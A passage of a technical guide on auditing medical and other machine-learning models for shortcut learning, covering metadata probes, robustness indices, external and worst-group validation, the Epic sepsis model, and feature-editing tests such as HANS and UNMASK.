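Another way to look for hidden clues is to keep the whole image and replace the label with one the image can't show. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained a standard image network on knee X-rays to predict which patients avoided refried beans or beer. It achieved an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Medical Independent (2025), an Irish newspaper for doctors. Such models rely on confounders such as X-ray equipment and clinical site, according to *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an article from the researchers' institution, Dartmouth Health. A disease classifier with an AUC of 0.73 on the same images may therefore have learned nothing about the disease.

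The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers stopped a network from using one clue, it learned another that it had not used before. An auditor should therefore search for shortcuts again after a developer removes one.

### Predicting the hospital from the embedding

The methods above find clues in the data. To find out which clues a particular model has learned, the auditor can run cases through it and save their embeddings. The auditor then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict metadata such as the hospital or scanner from those embeddings, and tests it on other patients. If the probe predicts the hospital better than chance, the embeddings contain information about the hospital.

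The probe can mislead if hospitals have different shares of ill patients. Suppose two hospitals supply 500 scans each, and 90% of the patients at one are ill but only 10% at the other. An embedding that encoded only illness would still let the probe name the right hospital 90% of the time. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), a software package for audits of this kind, avoids this problem by looking for information about the hospital or patient group among cases with the same label.

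Cajas and colleagues also tried 12 detection methods on artificial embeddings that contained no shortcut, and three raised a false alarm every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms. An auditor can check a detector for false alarms by randomly shuffling the hospital names and running it again.

Badgeley and colleagues could predict all 19 of their patient and hospital variables from the X-rays better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the order was urgent, compared with 0.78 for the fracture itself.

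The same problem affects pathology, where doctors examine stained tissue under a microscope. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue slightly differently. Developers train foundation models on tissue images and use their embeddings to build many classifiers, so a shortcut in one foundation model can spread widely. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten foundation models on 2,000 small images from five medical centres. A probe trained on the embeddings identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the type of cancer with only about 69% to 83%. The figures were 69% and 49% for an eleventh model, which the researchers did not count as a foundation model because it was trained on little data from a single tissue.

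### The robustness index

De Jong and colleagues also measured which kind of information dominates the embeddings. For each image, they found the 50 images with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours. They then counted the neighbours with the same cancer type as the image and those from the same centre, and added up each count over all images. Their robustness index is the first total divided by the second.

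Here is an example with one image, a cancer sample from hospital A, and its ten nearest neighbours:

| Neighbours | Number | Same class? | Same hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, hospital A | 4 | yes | yes |
| Cancer, hospital B | 1 | yes | no |
| Healthy, hospital A | 3 | no | yes |
| Healthy, hospital B | 2 | no | no |

If five neighbours share the class and seven share the hospital, the index is 5/7, or 0.71. A value below 1 means the hospital matters more than the disease. Nine of the ten foundation models scored below 1. Scores ranged from 0.74 for Phikon-v2 to 1.2 for Virchow2.

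A later version of the index ignores neighbours that match on both class and hospital or on neither. It measures the share of the remaining neighbours that have the same class, which is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 in the example. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the disease and the hospital have equal influence at 0.5. Jonah Kömen and colleagues used this version in 2026 to compare 20 foundation models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), citing an earlier version of their study, reports that the models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. These scores can't be compared with the older ones, because 0.877 means that the disease clearly dominates on the new scale but that the hospital dominates on the old one.

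BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of Kömen's team work, says the hospital could still be identified from every model's embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. Larger models trained on more varied data did best on the index.

The index can also miss weaknesses because it leaves out any image that has no informative neighbours. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that the index used only 10% to 46% of the images in one tumour set, depending on the model. Their alternative gives every image a score of (d₂ − d₁)/(d₂ + d₁), where d₁ is the average distance to the five nearest images with the same class but another centre, and d₂ is the average distance to the five nearest with another class but the same centre. If d₁ is 0.2 and d₂ is 0.3, the score is 0.2, which was also the median for the best models. All 20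 models had images on which the centre mattered at least as much as the disease, and the share of such images ranged from 9% to 99%.

### Information that is present but unused

A probe can show that an embedding contains information about the hospital, but the classifier built on that embedding may not use it. A simple classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. If the numbers that contain information about the hospital all have a weight of zero, the hospital has no effect on the output, even if a probe can easily identify it.

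Cajas and colleagues confuse the two when they cite the hip study as a case where the scanner predicted fractures perfectly. The perfect score was for predicting the scanner from the X-ray. Evidence that the fracture model used such information came from a separate test, in which Badgeley and colleagues chose patients without fractures who resembled the fracture patients, so that the suspect variables no longer predicted fractures. The model's AUC fell from 0.77 with randomly chosen patients to 0.67 after matching on all the patient variables, and to 0.52, about chance, after matching on the hospital variables as well. The model had therefore relied mainly on some of these variables. The scanner was probably one of them, but the researchers did not test it separately.

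Another team's hip model had an AUC of 0.99 both before and after matching, although there were fewer recorded variables to match on. The model first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and kept much more detail, which may have made shortcuts less useful.

Ebbert and Della Corte found that a model can perform better despite having more irrelevant information in its embeddings. They compared seven pathology models on nine slides, each from a different prostate cancer patient. Probes predicted an image's source slide most accurately from HistoEncoder's embeddings (90%, against 81% to 85% for the other models), but those embeddings also gave the best accuracy on new slides (60%, against 47% to 52%). Nine slides are too few to rank the models firmly, but the result shows that an auditor can't reject a model just because irrelevant information can be recovered from its embeddings.

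Still, the information is a risk when it predicts the label in the training data, because a classifier can then learn to use it. Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the centre increasingly predicted the disease. Models whose embeddings represented disease more strongly than centre lost less accuracy. The rank correlations were 0.88 to 0.93 on familiar centres and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones. BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant sample as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. To find out whether a classifier uses a suspect feature, the auditor has to change that feature and measure the effect on the output, or look inside the model.

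### Grouping the errors

Slice discovery starts from the model's mistakes. The auditor collects cases with known answers, has a program group those with similar embeddings, and looks for groups with unusually many errors. A person then examines each of these groups to see what its cases have in common. Cajas and colleagues name GEORGE and Domino as two methods that work this way.

At the hospital that tags its emergency scans, the tag rule gets 50 of 1,000 scans wrong. Suppose the embeddings encode both the tag and the lung shadow, and that the two err independently, as before. One group would then contain about 92 scans with a tag but no lung shadow, and the model would get about 21 of them wrong, or 23% compared with 5% overall. Someone who looked through those errors would see that the model had called healthy patients with tags ill, and would add the tag to the list.

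Grouping a model's errors can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut sometimes fails in the auditor's data. If every ill patient's scan had a tag and no healthy patient's did, a model that relied on the tag would make no errors to group. A group can also have many errors by chance. With 50 groups of 20 cases each and an error rate of 10%, about two groups would have five or more errors through luck, so the auditor should check any pattern on new cases.

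### Gaps in the list, and audits without the training data

A list made by experts leaves out any feature they did not think of. If Badgeley and colleagues had listed only age and sex, their fracture model would have passed, because its AUC was still 0.76 after matching on those two. Probes have the same limitation because they can be used to test only for features that somebody has recorded. Partial-input baselines and slice discovery can reveal features that nobody listed, so at least one of them is worth running even when the experts are confident.

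An auditor who buys or inspects a finished model often can't get the training data, and so can't run partial-input baselines or rank the data's features. Metadata prediction is then the most useful source of candidate features, because it needs only the model's embeddings and the auditor's own cases with a known site, scanner and date. If the vendor provides only final outputs, the auditor can still draw a causal diagram and group the model's errors using embeddings from a public model. Those groups may miss a clue that only the vendor's model encodes, so the auditor should also ask the vendor how the training data were collected and labelled.

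## Testing the model on new sites and on small subgroups

Once an auditor has a list of suspected features, the simplest test is to run the model on cases where those features no longer go together with the label. Other hospitals often have many such cases, and the original data usually contain a few. The test needs only the model's outputs and the correct answers, so it also works on a product bought from a vendor.

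### Holding out a site or a period

External validation means testing a model on data from a different place or time than the data used to build it. A random held-out test can't replace it, because the training and test sets share the same scanners, clerks and habits.

In a split by site, developers might train the model at hospitals A and B and test it at hospital C. The test can expose a model that relies on something peculiar to A and B, but only if C differs in that respect. In a split by time, they might train on cases up to 2024 and test on cases from 2025. This shows how the model performs with new equipment and a changing mix of patients, but if clerks still tag emergency scans the same way, a model that relies on those tags will pass. In either split, all of a patient's scans should be on the same side, or the model may score well by recognising patients.

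A site can be a single department or scanner within a hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to tell which department of one New York hospital had taken a portable chest X-ray, and it was right every time. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for this one hospital could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Holding out a department or scanner from training and testing the model on it would check for this shortcut.

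Developers with data from several sites can use leave-one-site-out testing, in which each site is the test set once. With four hospitals, they train four models, each on three hospitals, and test each model on the remaining one. Suppose three of the hospitals tag emergency scans and the fourth tags no scans. The models might score 93%, 94% and 93% at the hospitals that use tags and 65% at the one that doesn't. The average of 86% is well below the first three scores and far above the last. The 65% comes from the only model trained entirely on hospitals that use tags.

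These scores evaluate a training method, while the model that goes into use is usually a fifth one, trained on data from all four hospitals. The scores also provide only four observations of how hospitals differ, even if each hospital supplies thousands of scans. If developers use the scores to choose between designs, all four sites have influenced the model, so the final test needs another site.

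### Accuracy in the worst group

To find worst-group accuracy, the auditor groups the cases by label y and suspected feature a, computes P(prediction = y | Y = y, A = a) for each combination, and takes the lowest value. Jiang and colleagues define the equivalent measure for errors as the highest average loss of any group.

At the hospital that tags most of its emergency scans, suppose a network has learned to rely mainly on the tag and slightly on the lungs. Its results on 1,000 new scans might look like this:

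| Group | Scans | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag and illness agree | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Ill, no tag | 25 | 8 | 32% |
| Healthy, tagged | 25 | 8 | 32% |
| All | 1,000 | 947 | 94.7% |

The network's average accuracy is 94.7%, but its worst-group accuracy is 32%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The group figures also help predict accuracy at other sites. At a hospital that tags every scan and where half the patients are ill, the network would correctly classify 98% of the ill patients and 32% of the healthy ones, or 65% overall. This prediction assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same, which may not hold if the new hospital also has different scanners.

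Researchers compare training methods on benchmarks with the same structure. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the suspected feature is the background. The images are pictures of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water so that the two usually match. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, but the test set has 642 such images, enough to measure accuracy in that group to within four percentage points. The label and suspected feature are hair colour and gender in CelebA, and toxicity and mentions of particular social groups in CivilComments.

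These benchmarks record which group each example belongs to. Hospital data rarely include this, so someone may have to look through the scans and note which ones have a tag. Examples can't be grouped by a feature that nobody has listed.

### How many cases a subgroup needs

Eight correct answers out of 25 give only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy on this group. The usual 95% margin for an accuracy p measured on n cases is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.32 and n = 25, the margin is about 0.18, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 50%. That is precise enough to show that the model does far worse on this group than on the other 950 scans, but not to show that a repair has worked, because a rise from 8 correct to 11 could easily be luck.

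Each of the two small groups makes up 2.5% of this hospital's scans, so precise figures require a lot of data:

| Margin | Cases needed in the group | Scans to collect at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 84 | 3,360 |
| 5 points | 335 | 13,400 |
| 3 points | 929 | 37,160 |

The auditor can save work by searching the records for tagged scans of healthy patients and stopping at 335. This sample gives the accuracy for that group, but the auditor must weight each group's accuracy by its true share to get an overall figure.

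The formula fails when a model makes no errors in a group, because it then gives a margin of zero. A common rule of thumb is that no errors in n cases means an error rate of at most about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1%, an auditor therefore needs about 300 cases without an error.

As in slice discovery, a model tested on many small groups can do badly on one of them by chance, so the auditor should test the model again on fresh cases from the worst group.

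### What a fall in accuracy can mean

A model may do worse at a new hospital even if it isn't using a shortcut. Vallée (2026), in *Toward universal representations of the living*, separates shortcuts from two other causes, which can occur alongside them. The patients may differ, either in how many are ill or in what kinds of cases they are, or people may define or assign the labels differently.

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 98%, meaning it catches 98% of ill patients, and a specificity of 70%, meaning it clears 70% of healthy ones. Its accuracy is 84% where half the patients are ill but only 73% where a tenth are, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places. Comparing those two measures separately removes the effect of how common the disease is. They can still differ between hospitals if ill patients at the new one have milder disease that is harder to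 see, or if its doctors diagnose the disease with a different test. To check for this, an auditor can compare patients of similar severity and have the same experts relabel a sample from both hospitals.

Models often perform worse on external data, but many of the drops are small. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) reviewed six studies of models for CT and MRI scans and found a median drop in AUC of about 0.03. They also cite an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter dropped by at least 0.10.

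The most striking result in the 2025 review comes from a single study of a model that detects neck fractures, whose specificity fell from 94% to 70% on external data. Its sensitivity barely changed (85% to 86%). The external test had only 50 patients without a fracture, so the 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points, though even the upper end is well below 94%. The external patients were older, and Suleman and colleagues suggest that changes in older spines or differences in scan quality may explain the false alarms. The review reports no evidence of a shortcut. It describes external performance as consistently lower, but its table shows specificity rising in two of the other studies, from 87.2% to 91.2% and from 91% to 92.8%.

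### When a shortcut explains the fall

Stronger evidence comes from the main experiment by Zech and colleagues, the source of the well-known story about the metal token. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained at NIH to detect pneumonia had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. A model trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 on new patients there and 0.717 at NIH. Neither model did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the test could easily have missed a drop.

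These results alone don't prove that the model used a shortcut. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its pneumonia labels also included cases where the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

A third model, trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data together, had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sites and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone. The pooled score was higher than both because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. About 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other cases from NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone puts most of those with pneumonia above most of those without it. Zech and colleagues calculated that this ranking has an AUC of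 0.861. Much of the apparent fall in Indiana therefore came from the inflated pooled score.

To test whether networks use a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia, the researchers built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
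|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the models did at the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did in Indiana. The researchers changed only the link between hospital and disease, so this shows that the models were using the hospital as a shortcut. The gains at the training hospitals are well established, but the size of the losses in Indiana is less certain because the margins of error there overlap.

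The early COVID-19 classifiers, which were trained on images of infected and uninfected patients from different datasets, failed more severely. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee trained networks in the same way, with 408 images of infected patients, taken mostly from publications, and 112,120 images of uninfected patients from NIH. The AUC was 0.99 on new images from these sources but 0.76 on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The researchers expected training on the Spanish data to leave less room for shortcuts, since all of it came from one region, but that model's AUC still fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when they tested it on the first dataset.

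They also tested other explanations. Simpler models showed the same gap. The gap also remained when they counted patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which made a difference in labels an unlikely cause. Finally, they swapped the small left/right markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. This changed the outputs far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which is direct evidence that the model used the markers.

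The practical harm was probably small. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US medical records software company, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for it.

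Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Part of this fall in accuracy came from the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, whereas the Michigan team used clinical criteria. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

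In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues later found a more serious problem when they examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they used every prediction up to discharge, but 0.62 when they used only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were treating or testing for sepsis. The model's inputs included antibiotics, and a doctor who orders those for a suspected infection has little need for the alert.

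Early predictions also use less data, which may explain part of the fall. But the result strongly suggests that the model drew much of its accuracy from the doctors' own suspicions. Testing at more hospitals might not have revealed this, because doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis.

The original model's performance also varies between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results for 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Almost none of the variation between results was due to chance (the heterogeneity index was 99.7%). Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals suggesting that such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill.

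Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 on predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the old version's main weakness is less pronounced in the new one.

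All four systems had adjusted the new version to their own past records before using it. The study therefore tested it on later patients in those same systems, so the results do not show how an unadjusted copy would perform at a new hospital. The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a threshold chosen at one hospital could work badly at another. Even with a suitable threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 used the second.

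### Accuracy on the line

Despite these failures, accuracy on familiar data is often a good guide to which of several models will do best elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many image models on familiar and shifted data, including new versions of standard photo collections, satellite pictures and wildlife photographs from new cameras. Most models did worse on the shifted data, but those that did better on familiar data usually did better on shifted data too. When the researchers plotted one accuracy against the other on suitably scaled axes, the models lay close to a straight line. The pattern was weaker for some artificial distortions and for tissue images from new hospitals.

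If every shift behaved this way, a buyer could simply pick the model with the best held-out score. The chest-scan example shows how that can fail. At the hospital that tags every scan, the order of the models reverses:

| Model | First hospital | Hospital that tags every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Lung rule | 85% | 85% |
| Network that relies mainly on the tag | 94.7% | 65% |
| Tag rule | 95% | 50% |

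Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can do better on shifted data overall but worse on some subsets of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such subsets in the shifted data of standard benchmarks. They found subsets whose images shared recognisable features, and some contained more than half of the shifted data.

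Overall accuracy can hide a model's decline on a small subgroup. Suppose an external test has 1,000 cases. On 800 of them, a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 88%. On the other 200, it lowers accuracy from 70% to 50% because it relies more on a shortcut that fails there. Overall accuracy still rises from 78% to 80.4%, so the new model looks better even though it makes 40 more errors on those 200 cases.

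The choice of what to count can also hide a model's failures. Hospitals usually evaluate a sepsis model by each patient's highest score, but nurses and doctors see a series of separate predictions. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the new model's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 per hospital visit, but 0.75 to 0.86 when each prediction was scored separately for sepsis within the next four hours.

### A new site with the same shortcut

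A good result at a new site is reassuring about a particular feature only if that feature is related differently to the outcome there. If a second hospital also tags its emergency scans, the network that relies on the tag will score 94.7% there too. Testing it at ten more hospitals that do the same would make that figure more precise but would not make the model safer.

DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam almost as well on the other dataset as on the one they were trained on, with an AUC of at least 0.94. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both datasets, a model that detects sex will keep some of its accuracy without detecting the disease. Shortcuts may therefore also explain some of the model's performance in external testing, where its AUC was 0.76.

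A shortcut can appear in almost every hospital if it comes from common medical practice. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that models performed worse on two large US collections of chest X-rays when the researchers left out images with drains. Some of the drop could be because patients without drains had milder cases, but the result is consistent with a shared shortcut.

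Suppose 80% of X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest drain, and a model catches 95% of those but only 50% of the ones without a drain. It will catch 86% overall at any hospital with the same share of drains. In an emergency department, where new patients have no drain yet, it will miss half the cases, and these are the patients who most need a diagnosis.

Before choosing an external site, an auditor should therefore ask how it differs on each suspected feature. A phone call to the radiology department may be enough to find a hospital that uses the tag differently. There may be no hospital that differs in its use of drains, in which case the auditor has to report results separately for patients without a drain.

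## Changing one feature and measuring the effect on the output

A gap in accuracy between subgroups can suggest a shortcut but cannot confirm it, because the subgroups may differ in other ways (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023, *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*). For example, a model may do worse on patients without a chest drain only because their cases are milder.

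An intervention test compares a model's outputs on a case and on a copy with one feature changed. For example, an auditor might edit a chest drain out of an X-ray and run the model on both versions. The patient and the severity of the disease are the same in both, so if the edit changed nothing else, removing the drain caused any difference in the output. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct diagnosis or find a hospital where drains and collapsed lungs aren't correlated.

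### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, defined a numerical measure based on this idea. To test methods of explaining models, they needed models that they knew relied on a particular artefact, so they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In one dataset, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

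To calculate their spurious score, Adebayo and colleagues added a feature to inputs that lacked it and measured the share that the model switched to the suspect class, meaning the class that went with the feature in training. They left out inputs that the model already assigned to that class. They counted a model as relying on the feature if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts. These cut-offs pick out clear cases for an experiment. An auditor should not treat 0.85 as a safety limit, because a tag that changes 40% of a model's answers is already a serious problem.

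Suppose an auditor has 400 untagged chest scans that a model classified as healthy. Pasting the tag onto them switches 348 to "ill", a score of 0.87. But pasting anything onto a scan covers part of the image and adds sharp edges, which might also affect the model. As a control, the auditor pastes a blank patch of the same size in the same place, and 12 scans switch (0.03), so most of the effect comes from the tag itself. With 400 scans, the margin of error on 0.87 is about three percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between the two scores.

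The score misses effects that don't change the model's answer. If the tag raised the estimated probability of illness from 0.10 to 0.45 on every scan, and the model called a scan ill only above 0.50, the score would be zero. The auditor should also report the average change in probability. The reverse test, erasing the tag from tagged scans that the model called ill, is also worth running, because adding a tag can make the model call a healthy scan ill even if erasing one doesn't change its answer when the lungs are visibly diseased.

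### Editing images

Cutting and pasting works for tags, rulers and coloured patches, but it is hard to use for removing a pacemaker and filling in the anatomy behind it. Weng and colleagues instead edit the image with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps. A separate classifier that recognises pacemakers steers the image towards a version without one, while an automatically computed mask limits the changes to a small region. They also apply the method to chest drains and to the rulers that doctors place beside skin lesions.

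To check the test itself, they also built training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases had the suspected feature, and trained a separate classifier on each. If the test works, removing the feature should have the largest effect on the classifier trained with the strongest correlation.

A small mask doesn't work for features that affect the whole image, such as the patient's age or the direction of the X-ray beam. Xing, Rasal and colleagues built an image generator called RadCF for these features, described in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026). They checked that requesting no change returned nearly the same image, and that reversing an edit restored the original. They also used other classifiers to check that the target feature had changed and the other features had not.

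The last check shows how hard it is to change only one feature. When RadCF changed the beam direction, a classifier recognised the intended direction in 99.6% of the images. But a classifier for fluid around the lungs matched the patient's original status in only 72.6%, and three competing methods scored between 70.6% and 76.2%. Some of the mismatches may be the fluid classifier's errors, but if a diagnosis changed after such an edit, an auditor still could not safely attribute the change to the beam direction alone.

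An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular feature can use a program to search for edits that change the model's answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates this with a classifier that separates smiling from unsmiling faces. One edit changes the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by altering the mouth, which is the relevant feature. Another produces the same change by making a watermark more visible while leaving the mouth alone, which suggests that the classifier relies on the watermark.

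### Minimally changed sentences and table entries

With text, the auditor can change the suspected feature and keep the meaning, in which case the output should stay the same, or keep the feature and change the meaning, in which case the output should change. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set that applies the second method to the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. A model that only checks whether the first sentence contains all the words of the second will answer "yes" both times.

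HANS tests this rule and two narrower ones. One treats any unbroken stretch of the first sentence as implied by it, and the other does so only for complete grammatical units. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains "the artist slept" but does not imply it. For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They chose nouns that could plausibly fill either role, so that a model could not reject a sentence for being absurd. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in MNLI, the standard dataset they used to train the models.

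All four models did well on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were almost always right where the rules worked, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where the rules failed. BERT, then a leading language model, scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped. Guessing would score 50%, so accuracy this low is strong evidence that the models were following a systematic rule. In the training data, 2,158 examples supported the word-overlap rule and only 261 contradicted it, so there was little to steer the models away from it.

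RoBERTa, a later model similar in design to BERT, does better but unevenly. In tests reported in *UNMASK*, it got 81% of cases right where word overlap is misleading, compared with 10% for BERT, but only 30% where an unbroken stretch of words is misleading.

With tabular data, the edit changes one entry in the table. In the invented asthma example, changing "asthma" from "yes" to "no" would raise the model's estimate of the risk of death from 8% to 11%. That increase would expose the dangerous asthma rule without anyone having to read the model. The same test would have worked on the neural networks that Caruana's team rejected as unreadable, but only for features the team thought to change.

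### From patterns in the data to verified reliance

HANS depended on researchers who already suspected three rules. UNMASK, published in August 2026, automates both the search for patterns and the test of whether a model uses them. For MNLI it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short computer rules, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". This produced 625 candidates.
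2. The program merges duplicates and repairs or drops faulty rules, which left 172.
3. It looks for patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part, then keeps the ten best.
4. It checks whether the model predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer. The computer rule confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the answer.
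6. The program measures how far the model's probability for the associated label falls. The pattern counts as used if the average fall exceeds three percentage points and is statistically significant.

Nine of the ten patterns passed the last step for BERT, and six passed it for RoBERTa. Four of them illustrate that a pattern's correlation with the label in the data is a poor guide to how much a model relies on it. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

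| Pattern | Odds ratio | Average change in probability | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | 3.49 | −15.0 points | both models |
| The second sentence contains a negation | 2.86 | −7.9 points | both models |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | 5.39 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | 10.01 | −7.4 points | neither |

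The pattern with the strongest correlation failed the test for both models, but this is weak evidence that the models don't use it. The program had only 27 usable examples, and the average fall was larger than for some patterns that passed. By the paper's estimate, a test that small had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, so "inconclusive" would be a better verdict than "not used".

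### Removing one piece of an image at a time

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (April 2026), Kang, Anzaku and colleagues study a vision transformer, a neural network that divides an image into patches called tokens. The version they studied uses 196 tokens. Their program removes one token, measures how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls, puts the token back, and repeats this for each remaining token.

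It then divides the largest fall outside a box around the object by the largest fall inside it. If removing the most important background token lowers the output by 0.12 and removing the most important token in the box lowers it by 0.08, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the model relies more on something outside the object. A second index divides the average fall outside the box by the average fall inside it.

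Older methods cover part of the image with a black or blurred patch, and the patch itself can affect the output. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a standard image network called a partly masked panda a soccer ball and a masked corgi a doormat. Vision transformers given only the unmasked tokens classified the same pictures correctly.

Three vision transformers had the same architecture but different training. On 26,317 photographs that all three classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.35 for one model and 0.64 and 0.68 for the others. The method also picked out watermarks and, in some mammograms, fat tissue outside the breast.

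The method is better for finding suspicious regions than for confirming shortcuts, because a high ratio does not prove that a model uses one. Pictures of ping-pong balls had average ratios between 3.2 and 4.8, probably because a ball can be as small as one token, which leaves the model to rely on the ball's surroundings. Kang and colleagues have not validated the ratios against known shortcuts. When they compared their method with one that adds noise to the object or the background, the two methods gave different results for which mattered more in 21% to 41% of images.

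### How an edit can mislead

Editing one feature of a text often changes others. In *RATE* (2024), Reber, Richardson and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite texts for reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. GPT-4o corrected typing errors even when they told it to change nothing else. To measure how much this distorted their estimates, they added errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be about zero. One misspelt review scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6, so the vowel seemed to lower the score by two points.

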